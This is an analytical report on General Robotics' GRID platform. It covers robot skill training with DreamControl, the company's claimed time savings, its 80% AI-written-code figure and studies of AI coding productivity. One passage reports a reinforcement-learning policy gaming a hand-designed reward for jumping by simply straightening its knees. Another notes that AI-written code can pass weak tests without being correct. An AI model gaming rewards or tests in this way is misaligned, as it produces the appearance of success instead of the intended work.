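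DreamControl generates its data differently, and it does not start from a particular video. Its user gives a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", to a model trained on recordings of human movement. The user also specifies where a joint should be at a certain time. The model produces a motion of about ten seconds, and the software adapts it to the robot and builds a scene around it. It places the object at

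p + R × d

where *p* and *R* are the position and orientation of the robot's wrist at the moment of contact, and *d* is where the object should be relative to the wrist. Each motion therefore comes with a scene in which it roughly works. The software also varies the timing, the target position, and the object's weight and friction.

**Training the policy.** DreamControl trains the policy with reinforcement learning in 8,192 simulated environments running at once on one graphics processor. The robot earns rewards for staying close to the generated motion, moving smoothly, keeping its balance, and completing the task. Kalaria and colleagues compared different sets of rewards over 1,000 random simulated scenes. The table shows the success rates for four of their 11 tasks.

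| Task | Reward for success only | Success plus hand-designed hints | Following the motion only | Following the motion and success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up an object | 0% | 15.1% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Press a button | 0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Open a drawer | 0% | 24.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Jump | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the robot was rewarded only for success, it failed every task because it never found a useful movement by chance. Hand-designed hints were enough to teach it to press a button. For the jump, however, the hint rewarded the robot for raising its pelvis, so it just straightened its knees. Giving it a human motion to follow accounted for most of the improvement, which is a good reason to start with a video. The finished policy can work without the motion, because the motion only needs to affect the reward during training.

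DreamControl still needed a lot of human help. People specified when the hands should open and close, filtered out bad motions, and adjusted the target positions by trial and error until the robot's hand ended up in the right place. *DreamControl-v2* (Harithas, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up mostly by General Robotics staff, removed much of this work. It converted the human recordings to the robot's body before training the motion model, so users could give the model targets for the robot directly. Software then discarded the bad motions.

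They compared this with a fully automatic version of the original method on two hard tasks, opening a drawer and squatting to pick something up. The automatic version of the original succeeded 4% of the time on average, while the new method succeeded 96% of the time on the drawer and 94% on the squat. With human help, the original had already reached 100% on drawers in its own tests, so the main gain was a reduction in human labour. The filters still use different conditions for different tasks, but an AI agent could plausibly write those conditions.

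Pouring is one of the new method's eight skills. A simulated humanoid succeeded at it 92% of the time, with its hand an average of 3 centimetres from the intended point. That might be accurate enough for pouring into a wide beaker, but not into a narrow flask. DreamControl produced the policy that picked up the bag of crisps in the humanoid test, so General Robotics has used it in GRID, but the press release does not connect it with the laboratory pouring skill.

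Newer models may make much of this process unnecessary. *Skild AI Taps NVIDIA Physical AI to Teach Robots New Tasks From a Single Video* (Nvidia, 2026) describes Skild's S1, which can take on a new task from a video without retraining. Skild estimates that one short video can be as useful as about 380 hands-on examples, which might take a person 50 to 100 hours to collect. If S1 can learn to pour this way, a platform like GRID could use a similar model and skip the data generation and training, though it would still need a simulation for testing.

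### Deployment and evaluation

In simulation, a policy can use the exact position, weight and friction of every object, information it won't have in a laboratory. Kalaria and colleagues therefore retrained their policies without this information before using them on a real humanoid. A camera and an object detector supplied the object's position, but the detector was so slow that the robot used only the first image and treated the object as stationary. A beaker usually stays still, but the liquid level changes throughout the pour, so a pouring robot needs faster feedback.

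Once the skill is running, the agents have to detect when it fails. In the navigation experiment, the simulator reported each collision. On a laboratory bench, GRID would need some other signal, such as a camera to spot spills or a scale under the beaker.

The agents then have to find the cause. *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* describes matching identifiers that link the user's request to the plan, the code and the record of what the robot did. These would let an agent trace a spill back through each step. If the tube always stops a centimetre to the left of the beaker, the calibration is probably wrong. If the error changes between attempts, the agent might check whether the segmentation model is confusing the beaker with its reflection. If the tube is in the right place and the liquid still overshoots, the tilt needs adjusting.

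Koetsier reports that GRID automatically finds and fixes problems with AI models and calibration, but gives no example. In Ren and colleagues' system, an agent similarly tries tasks in simulation, analyzes its failures and stores reusable skills. These skills transfer to real robots through a shared set of commands.

According to General Robotics, GRID continuously identifies what to build, test or fix next across every connected robot. The press release does not say whether an engineer approves a revised skill before it reaches a customer's robot. If one does, the loop can run only as fast as that engineer can review the revisions.

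### Memory and knowledge graphs

The loop should get faster if agents can reuse what earlier jobs taught them. GRID already had two kinds of memory in 2025.

Observational memory records what a robot has seen. GRID stores written descriptions of camera images alongside embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for images with similar content. General Robotics drove a robot around an office and then asked GRID where it had seen a box labelled "OXG". GRID described the black shelf that held the box and retrieved the picture. Given a stock photograph of a UR5 arm, GRID also found the arm in the robot's images, although the robot had never passed close to it. A written description would probably have left out such a distant object.

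Operational memory records what a robot has done, including tool calls, code and results. It can also hold manuals and rules. In one test, General Robotics loaded the US rules for small drones and asked GRID to approve a roof scan at 420 feet. GRID refused, citing the 400-foot limit, but added that the flight might be legal if the building was tall enough.

The knowledge graphs announced in 2026 appear to extend operational memory. Similarity search works well for finding similar pictures. A graph also records how things are related, for example that a skill uses a particular depth model, that the model failed on clear glass, and that replacing it fixed the problem. If another laboratory wanted to pour with a different arm, an agent could follow these links, choose the better depth model immediately, and spend its time on the parts that depend on the arm. The press release does not describe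 the graphs' structure or how agents search them.

Reusing lessons can also spread mistakes. In the navigation experiment, the agent learned to look for walls in the upper part of the image. Whether that rule works depends on the height and angle of the car's camera. If a robot's camera points upwards, the same rule might pick out the ceiling. The graph would have to store each lesson with the conditions in which it worked.

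Learning from customers' data while protecting it is a harder problem. General Robotics says that every failure improves later deployments and that customers' data and intellectual property stay protected, or "walled off" in SiliconANGLE's words. Both can be true if GRID shares only general lessons. A laboratory reveals little about itself if GRID shares the fact that a depth model fails on clear glass, but a video of the laboratory's bench might reveal an unpublished experiment. Many useful lessons fall between these two examples. A record of why a robot dropped a new car part, for instance, could help other factories handle similar parts but could also show a competitor what the part looks like.

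Skild handles this by contract. Nvidia reports that experience from Skild's commercial deployments can inform Skild's shared model only "where customer agreements permit". General Robotics' press release does not explain which experience the company can share between customers. General Robotics has only about a dozen customers, so strict limits on sharing would leave its platform with little shared experience beyond drivers, calibration methods and the known faults of AI models. Sharing those would still help, especially with onboarding and model ingestion. A new skill such as pouring depends more on the details of the customer's site, which customers have the most reason to keep private.

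## What do the 99% and other time savings measure?

The 99% figure almost certainly refers to onboarding, after which the laboratory arm still can't pour. The arithmetic supports this reading. The share of time saved is

1 − (new time / old time)

and the answer depends on how many hours there are in a month. A 30-day month has 720 hours, but an engineer works only about 160 of them. Three days are 72 hours or, at eight working hours a day, 24.

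| Job | Before | After, at best | Saving, counting every hour | Saving, counting working hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot onboarding | One month | 2 hours | 99.7% | 98.75% |
| Model ingestion | Three days | 20 minutes | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| Skill transfer | Three days | 1.5 hours | 97.9% | 93.75% |

The 99.7% and "nearly 98%" that Koetsier gives for onboarding and skill transfer match the column that counts every hour, including nights and weekends. Counting this way is fair for measuring how long a customer waits for a robot, but it exaggerates the saving in engineers' work because it includes hours when engineers aren't working.

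Near 100%, a small difference in the percentage of time saved means a large difference in speed, so the two columns differ more than they appear to. Onboarding is 360 times faster counting every hour and 80 times faster counting only working hours. Skill transfer is 48 times faster by the first count and 16 times faster by the second.

### What would a 99% cut in training require?

General Robotics did not report how long it previously took to create a new skill, the item closest to training. But a 99% cut means the job used to take 100 times as long, so multiplying each reported time for making or deploying a skill by 100 gives the implied earlier time.

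| Reported time | What it covers | Earlier time that a 99% cut would imply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two days (press release) | Creating and deploying a new skill | 200 days |
| "A few hours", taken here as three (Koetsier) | A robot's first new task | 300 hours, or 12.5 full days |
| 10 to 15 minutes (Koetsier) | Deploying later skills | About 17 to 25 hours |

Two hundred days for one skill is longer than some entire laboratory robot projects take. A baseline of 17 to 25 hours is easier to believe, but the saving could then come from installing skills faster rather than from robots learning them faster.

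The reported times also vary widely. Two full days is about 200 to 300 times as long as 10 to 15 minutes. The company defines a skill broadly enough to include everything from an object detector to a trained policy, which could explain most of this gap.

An agent can work quickly when it can reuse existing parts, as it did when picking up the apple. The library of parts mattered a great deal in another test in *Agentic Architectures for Robotics*, in which three commercial coding agents tried to write a pick-and-place script for the same type of arm. All three succeeded with GRID's skills and robot commands, although one needed some human guidance, and all three failed with the robot commands alone.

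A few hours would be enough for an agent to write something new and debug it over several simulator runs, as it did with the navigation skill. Two days could cover building a simulation, training a policy, testing it and moving it to a real robot. If so, all three times can be true, but they describe different jobs, and only the two-day job clearly includes training.

The order of the tasks also matters, because a robot's later tasks can reuse the calibration, the simulation and perhaps most of the code from its first. The drop from a few hours to 15 minutes is then a saving from repetition. Fares and Herbold note that robot programmers typically adapt earlier programs instead of starting from scratch, so a fair comparison would let human engineers reuse their old code too.

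### What does "as little as" leave out?

The press release compares best-case new times with old times that appear to be typical, which makes the savings look larger. If the fastest onboarding under the old system took a week, or 40 working hours, the saving between the two best cases would be 95%.

The typical saving could be much smaller than the advertised one. Suppose GRID onboards five robots in 2, 6, 20, 40 and 120 working hours. General Robotics could truthfully advertise "as little as two hours", even though the median robot took 20 hours, a saving of 87.5% on a 160-hour month, and the average was 37.6 hours, a saving of 76.5%. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the press release. SiliconANGLE's "at most" wording would make 97.9% the smallest saving on skill transfer instead of the largest.

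*SemaPLC* (2026), a paper about AI agents that program the industrial computers controlling factory machines, shows that the best time saving can be far above the average. One engineer described an urgent job that arrived just before a holiday. The team expected to work overtime but finished the code in a day with the agents' help. Programming and debugging usually take about one person-month per project, so finishing in one person-day would save around 95%. The average saving across several projects was 45%, which is still very good and probably a better guide to what a new customer would get.

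The old month and the new two hours may also differ in whether GRID already supported the robot. Someone has to write a driver the first time GRID is used with a brand of robot, but a second arm of the same model needs calibration and no new driver. If the month was for a new robot and the two hours were for a familiar one, part of the saving comes from reusing earlier work. General Robotics could reasonably count that as a benefit of the platform, but it isn't evidence that AI agents do the same work 80 or 360 times faster.

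### Whose time does Auto Engineering save?

"One month" could mean that the customer waited a month, or that engineers worked for a month. Kapoor told Bishop that the old process took "a team of experts". If three engineers worked full-time for a month, onboarding took 480 hours of labour, and one engineer supervising GRID for two hours would save 99.6% of those hours.

But robot projects also involve a lot of waiting. Perhaps the engineers worked for only 40 hours and spent the rest of the month waiting for a missing cable or for permission to use the customer's network. AI agents can't make the cable arrive sooner. If the old figure includes such delays and the new one counts only the time after everything is ready, the two figures measure different things.

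Computing time can rise while elapsed time falls. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*, a news story, describes an experiment in which AI agents trained robots to do tasks including Push-T, a standard test in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. One agent took nearly five hours to reach a 99% success rate. Four agents took three hours, and eight took two. Using eight agents cut the elapsed time by more than half but took 16 agent-hours instead of nearly five. The robots often stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model.

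The extra computing may well be worth it for a customer. An engineer's hour usually costs much more than an agent's, and a stopped production line can cost more than both. But General Robotics hasn't published how much labour or computing went into its two hours, so the time saved can't be converted directly into money saved.

### How much of a robot project is onboarding?

Fitting robots into a customer's operations can take from days to years, according to Tola's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration*, written with a Danish integrator. The short projects usually involve ready-made packages for popular jobs. For custom work, Sprovieri's *Working With Systems Integrators* gives 12 to 14 weeks for a simple automated assembly system and 48 to 52 weeks for a complex one.

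Labman, a company that builds laboratory robots, gives estimates for work more like the pouring task. One project needed at least 18 weeks from the customer's first payment to final testing and staff training. Another needed 30 weeks, which included designing and building the robot modules and checking for carryover, the contamination of one sample by traces of the previous one.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a longer job:

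speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the total time that the part used to take, and *s* is how many times faster the part has become. Suppose onboarding takes one month of a six-month project, so *p* is 1/6. If onboarding falls from 720 hours to two, *s* is 360, and the whole project becomes 1 / (5/6 + 1/2,160), or about 1.2, times faster. The customer waits about five months instead of six. If only working hours are counted, *s* is 80 and the project is still about 1.2 times faster. Even instant onboarding would make the project only 1.2 times faster, because the other five months remain.

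The next table applies the same calculation to the published project lengths. It assumes that each project originally included a month of onboarding, which may not be true.

| Project | Usual length | Length with two-hour onboarding | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple assembly system | 12–14 weeks | About 8–10 weeks | 1.4–1.6 times |
| Laboratory system, shorter estimate | 18 weeks | About 14 weeks | 1.3 times |
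| Laboratory system, longer estimate | 30 weeks | About 26 weeks | 1.2 times |
| Complex assembly system | 48–52 weeks | About 44–48 weeks | 1.1 times |

Saving a month on a simple project is a big improvement that customers would notice. But the calculation assumes that the stages happen one after another. If a workshop spends that month building the fixtures that hold the parts, faster onboarding might not make the project finish any sooner.

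In *BANSAI*, Alt, Dvorak and colleagues (2024) describe the stages that usually fill the other months. An engineer writes the program, then refines it on the physical robot until it is fast and reliable enough. The system goes through acceptance tests and safety certification, and moves into the production line. Engineers then raise its speed gradually, adjusting the settings to cope with vibration, changes in lighting and parts from different suppliers. Alt and colleagues say the initial programming is only a small part of the total effort.

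Much of the remaining work is physical or involves other people. In one project Tola describes, the integrator had to change the design because the site had changed and a pole now blocked the robot's path. Tola also found that safety documentation takes a long time, especially for a new kind of process. *Robots and COVID-19* (2020) reports that installing robots to work alongside people often takes longer than planned because of problems with supplying parts to the robot, holding them in place, changing grippers and keeping workers safe.

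*Models Matter* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the hours spent on a research project in which 22 robots learned to handle 22 objects. The learning trials took about 80 hours, compared with 600 for designing the software and network and 150 for preparing the objects and fixtures. Learning was therefore less than a tenth of this combined time, and eliminating it would have sped up the combined work by a factor of only about 1.1. The one-time setup included 30 hours installing the robots' software and 310 hours working on their tables, including levelling.

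This is a research laboratory, and a factory that buys a finished system won't spend 600 hours designing a network. The laboratory's figures also support General Robotics in one respect, since software was by far the largest item and AI agents are good at writing software. But neither the headline about training nor the onboarding figure includes the 310 hours spent on tables.

General Robotics could fairly reply that Auto Engineering speeds up more than onboarding. If the six-month project also included a month of building skills, and GRID cut that to two days, the project would take just over four months, almost 1.5 times as fast. GRID might also help adjust settings after installation, though safety certification limits this. Alt and colleagues explain that engineers can tune a robot within the range of speeds and forces its certificate covers, but larger changes to the program may require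 recertification.

Amdahl's law also applies to only one project at a time. For General Robotics, which has about 50 employees, the more important benefit may be that engineers who no longer spend a month on each robot can serve more customers. Kapoor called the old process "clearly non-scalable", and freeing up that time could largely solve the problem even if each customer's project finished only a few weeks sooner.

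Customers who keep a robot for years may care less about onboarding than about new skills. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) reports that robot makers typically design for at least 16,000 hours of operation. At two eight-hour shifts a day, five days a week, that is nearly four years, and a month of onboarding adds only about 2%. But a factory that changes products every month might need a new skill each time. Its saving depends mostly on the figure for new skills, the only one with no earlier time to compare it with.

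### How could General Robotics measure the typical saving?

The company would need to test many robots, including several of each form factor and some from brands GRID has never connected. For each one, it should decide in advance when timing starts and ends. Timing for onboarding could start when the arm is bolted down and switched on, and end when the gripper reaches a set of marked points to within two millimetres. For the pouring skill, it could start when the customer describes the task and end when the robot fills 95 out of 100 beakers without a spill.

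Engineers working without Auto Engineering should do the same jobs, using their old code and the same start and end points. The results should include the median, the slowest cases and any robots that GRID never managed to connect, since leaving out failures would make the typical time look too short. They should also list elapsed time, engineers' hours and computing time separately.

The time saved also depends on who uses the system. Fares and Herbold compared robot engineers' work with and without an AI agent, and found that using the agent well depended more on experience with AI than on experience with robots. General Robotics' staff know GRID better than customers do, so their times may be shorter.

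*Holistic Optimization of Modular Robots* (2025) shows that such reporting can be simple and still convey what a normal case looks like and how often a person had to step in. The researchers built and programmed robots for ten test cases, using designs and movements that software had worked out in simulation. On average, assembly took 35 minutes, including taking apart the previous robot, and programming took 19. The robots completed the task in nine cases. In six, someone first had to adjust the robot's position or movements to avoid a collision. When the planned path led to a collision, programming took about eight minutes longer.

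A training-time figure needs to come with the robot's success rate and working speed at the end of training. *Models Matter* also tested four assembly tasks with German companies. The robots learned the tasks in between 20 minutes and three hours, but took three to four times as long as a person to do each one. One job that took a person 80 seconds took the robot nearly six minutes. Training time measured only up to the first successful attempt leaves out the time engineers would need to make the robot fast enough for the production line.

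General Robotics probably already has much of this information in GRID's knowledge graphs, so it may only need to add the start and finish times and publish the medians.

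## What does it mean that AI wrote 80% of the code?

The 80% figure is about who wrote GRID's software, not how long the work took. Companies calculate such shares in several ways, which can give very different results.

### Ways of counting

A hypothetical robotics company starts the year with 200,000 lines of code, all written by human programmers. During the year, its engineers accept 90,000 lines from AI tools, rewrite 10,000 of those, and type another 10,000 from scratch. They merge the resulting 100,000 lines into the official codebase in 1,000 separate changes. AI wrote all the code in 600 of these changes, some of it in 350, and none in 50. The company's AI agents also write 100,000 lines of experiments and one-off robot programs that never enter the codebase.

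| What the company counts | Calculation | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines in the codebase at the end of the year | 80,000 / 300,000 | 27% |
| Merged changes that AI wrote entirely | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Lines merged during the year | 80,000 / 100,000 | 80% |
| Lines that began as accepted AI suggestions | 90,000 / 100,000 | 90% |
| All lines from the year, including one-off programs | 180,000 / 200,000 | 90% |
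| Merged changes with any AI-written code | 950 / 1,000 | 95% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these numbers. Measuring by accepted suggestions gives a high share because most tracking software still counts a suggestion as accepted after an engineer has rewritten it, as the recruitment firm Second Talent (2026) points out.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reported that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the lines being merged to production. Anthropic's leaders had been saying 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code. Even the lower figure may understate Claude's share, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's work. Other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines, so people typed fewer than 20%.

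The average can also hide large differences between teams. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first said AI was writing 90% of the code there, he added that this was true "on many teams", not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that only a minority of teams had reached 90% of merged lines, and that the company's average was more like 50%.

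### What General Robotics has disclosed

General Robotics has not published how it calculated the 80% figure, what period the figure covers, or how it treats AI-written code that an engineer later edits. It also hasn't said whether tests and configuration files count, or which AI wrote the code. The AI could be GRID's own agents or a coding tool that any company can buy. The press release, as carried by Bernama, describes GRID as "auto-engineering its own processes", a phrase that covers jobs such as onboarding and may not refer to the platform's source code.

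The company also hasn't said whether the 80% includes the programs that GRID writes for robots. Koetsier's phrase, "GRID's own code", suggests that it doesn't, and that the figure covers only the platform itself, such as the drivers and the software that runs the skills. But the two are hard to separate. GRID's apple program, for example, began as a one-off and became a reusable tool, while a driver that an agent writes for a new arm is part of the platform from the start. Still, if the company had counted every robot program, 80% would be surprisingly low, because GRID's agents write those programs in bulk and people write few of them.

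The figure could describe GRID's whole codebase or only its recent code. The company started in 2023, when AI coding tools were much weaker, so people presumably wrote most of the early code. Suppose they wrote all of the old code, *H* lines, and that AI has written 95% of the *N* lines added since. For AI's share of the whole to reach 80%,

0.95N / (H + N) = 0.8

which gives N ≈ 5.3H. The new code would have to be more than five times as long as the old. That is possible for a company that has grown so quickly, particularly if agents now produce code much faster than people did. But most companies that publish such figures are counting new code, and General Robotics probably is too.

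### Was 80% unusual by September 2026?

An 80% share wasn't unusual for a company that builds AI. Google said on 22 April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Particle News (2026) noted that Google hadn't defined the measure, so it could be counting lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was vaguer still. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) explains that his 80% could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines or that it helps in some way with 80% of the coding. Brockman's remark that it's "hard to know what percent is not" fits the second meaning better.

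Anthropic's newest figure comes from the documents for its stock market listing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-written brief from a Chinese financial news site, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September. Microsoft's latest figure is from April 2025, when chief executive Satya Nadella gave it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, lists it alongside newer figures from other firms. The figure for Snap, the company behind Snapchat, comes from TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

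| Company | AI's share | Date | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Over 90% | September 2026 | Contributions to the codebase |
| Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production |
| OpenAI | About 80% | About May 2026 | The company's code, with no definition |
| Google | 75% | April 2026 | New code that engineers approved, with no unit |
| Snap | At least 65% | April 2026 | New code |
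| Microsoft | 20–30% | April 2025 | Code in some projects |

Other companies' published figures aren't comparable with General Robotics' 80%. Meta's is a target. TechSpot reports that the company wanted 65% of the engineers in some teams to use AI for more than 75% of their code by mid-2026. According to *Vibe Coding*, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes a week that contain no human-written code, but this can't be converted to a share without the total number of changes. OpenAI (2026) says its average engineer generates 99% of their output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) with its coding agent, Codex. That figure compares Codex with ChatGPT and excludes anything the engineers type themselves.

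Some engineers were using AI to write 100% of their code long before September. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as saying he had shipped 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude.

AI wrote well under 80% of the code at typical companies. In a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, AI generated 47% of new code (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) put the share at about 30% in the first quarter, based on developers' own estimates at more than 500 organisations. EconoTimes cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, that put the share at 42% in 2025. That figure includes code that AI had only "significantly assisted".

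An 80% share was high for the software industry but normal for its leading companies. General Robotics is more like those companies because it is small and new and sells AI agents, so it would have been more surprising if its engineers still wrote most of their code by hand.

### Share of code and share of work

Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, collected figures showing that these two shares can differ widely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's merged code but "leads" only 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In most of the remaining work, AI does large parts of the job under close human direction.

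A robotics company has even more work outside the code. Before an agent can write anything useful for the laboratory pouring task, someone has to decide how much liquid should go into the beaker, how many drops on the bench are acceptable, and what the arm should do if the tube is empty. A person or another agent then has to review the code, and the robot has to try it. If each test pour takes a minute, including refilling the tube, 100 pours take an hour and 40 minutes, whether a person spent a week on the program or an agent wrote it in 30 seconds. When a pour fails, the fault might be in the code, but it might also be a loose camera mount that an engineer has to tighten by hand.

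Even in ordinary software companies, writing code makes up only 25% to 35% of the work of developing software, according to Dubach (2026). Dubach also cites monitoring of 250,000 developers, in which the median developer wrote code for 52 minutes a day.

Amdahl's law, which limits how much a faster onboarding step can shorten a whole robot project, applies here as well. As a hypothetical example, suppose that writing code takes 30% of engineers' time at General Robotics and that AI removes 80% of that. The engineers save 24% of their time, so in the same hours they can produce

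1 / (1 − 0.3 × 0.8) = 1 / 0.76 ≈ 1.3

times as much. Even if AI wrote all of the code instantly, the answer would be only about 1.4.

This example assumes that writing 80% of the code saves 80% of the writing time. AI may be writing the easier parts, such as standard tests and file conversions, while people write the hard ones. If the AI-written 80% used to take only half of the writing time, engineers would produce about 1.2 times as much. Extra reviewing could also lower the example's 1.3 to about 1.2 if it took up another 10% of engineers' original time.

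But agents could also speed up the other 70% of the work. If they halved the time for specification, review, testing and debugging, output would rise to 1 / (0.06 + 0.35), or about 2.4 times its original level. Auto Engineering is aimed at this kind of work. If it works as General Robotics describes, it could matter much more to the company's productivity than the share of code that AI writes.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck as engineers produce more code. The Claude Code team has responded by no longer expecting anyone to understand the whole program. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the program's code, and one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

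Elsewhere, reviewers seem to be checking code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. The drop in comments may partly reflect cleaner code, or AI reviewers catching the obvious mistakes first, but people are probably also reading less of what they approve.

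### Do programmers work faster with AI?

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed tasks they wanted to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

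METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, more varied projects and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first study. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | When | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 16 | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original group | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
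| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI helped. Still, the returning programmers went from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up in well under a year. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found that AI made programmers 6% faster overall, and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected it to help a lot. The programmer who benefited most was an estimated 25% faster.

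Randomised trials are good at isolating AI's effect on a single task, but a company cares about how much work it finishes. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied AI's effect on whole companies using records from 718 firms, covering about 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools early with those at firms that adopted them later or never. After a firm adopted AI agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review.

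The firms did not clearly finish more work. Chen and Stratton found small increases in completed tasks and projects that could easily be due to chance, and their data rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also looked for signs that tasks had become bigger and found none. The extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The firms' engineers and projects varied widely, but this is the pattern Amdahl's law predicts.

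### Why these studies may understate current agents

METR thinks its second experiment missed much of the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some of the keenest users stayed out. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, which makes the measured effect too small. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours alone.

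Timing a task is also harder when an agent does most of it, because the programmer can work on something else while the agent runs. METR found that participants struggled to record their time in these cases, and it considers its measurements unreliable for people who run several agents at once. Chen and Stratton count a firm as having adopted agents even if only some of its engineers use them, which dilutes the measured effect on those who do.

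AI tools have also improved since the end of Chen and Stratton's data. Anthropic says the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, which would mean it almost tripled between then and General Robotics' announcement. Early results also may not show the eventual effect of agents, because firms need time to reorganise around them. For instance, a firm where review is the bottleneck can give more of the reviewing to AI.

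Some of the benefit comes from work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A study that times the same task with and without AI would not measure this benefit.

The research institute Epoch AI looked for such large gains in the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It estimated that on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced code that would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit, partly because AI models made them and partly because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

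Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and 金融界 reports that the multiple passed 45 in the third quarter. Anthropic called even the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

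Engineers at a company like General Robotics in September 2026 probably gain more from AI than the 12% ceiling in Chen and Stratton's data, because they are skilled users working with newer models. They probably gain less than Anthropic's staff say they do, because so much of their work involves waiting for a physical robot.

### Is the code any good?

*AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026) cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode in which AI-written code passed security checks only 55% of the time. The models in that report are now more than a year old, and current ones are much better programmers.

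At Anthropic, many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks also rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, although another copy of Claude judged the results. AI can also improve human code. Anthropic had Claude review old changes to its website's code and found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Anthropic has unusually good engineers and early access to its own models, so other firms may do less well.

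Chen and Stratton found that reviewers sent back more changes after firms adopted agents. The changes may have been lower in quality or larger, or reviewers may have trusted them less.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted by The Next Web, distinguishes code that passes the tests it was given from code that is correct, secure and easy to maintain. GRID's navigation script, for example, only had to pass a weak test. More AI-written code like it would raise the 80% figure without improving the robots. A more useful number would be how often General Robotics' engineers have to repair or withdraw AI-written code after it reaches a customer's robot, compared with code they wrote themselves.

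## How well can AI agents program and train robots?

A company's robots can be unreliable at handling objects even if AI wrote most of its code. General Robotics gave Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot three levels of help with programming the UR5e arm for the pick-and-place test in *Agentic Architectures for Robotics*.

| What the agent could use | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
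| GRID's robot commands and AI skills | Worked on attempt 2 | Worked on attempt 1 | Worked on attempt 3, with human help |
| GRID's robot commands only | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| The manufacturers' software only | Failed | Failed | Failed |

With only GRID's commands, the agents couldn't build working perception or planning, or access existing models for either task. With only the manufacturers' software, they wrote valid joint commands that produced useless behaviour.

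General Robotics concluded that its robot commands are "necessary but not sufficient", and that ready-made skills supply most of what is missing. The results support the point about skills, as expected, since a program can't pick up an object it can't find. A human engineer would have downloaded a segmentation model to find it. The results don't show that the commands are necessary, because the company never tried its skills with the manufacturers' software. An agent with a good grasp planner might have worked well with the UR5e's own commands.

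The comparison covers one task and counts attempts until a program worked, which is weak evidence of how often the finished program picks up the object. It is also more than a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

### Do agents still need ready-made skills?

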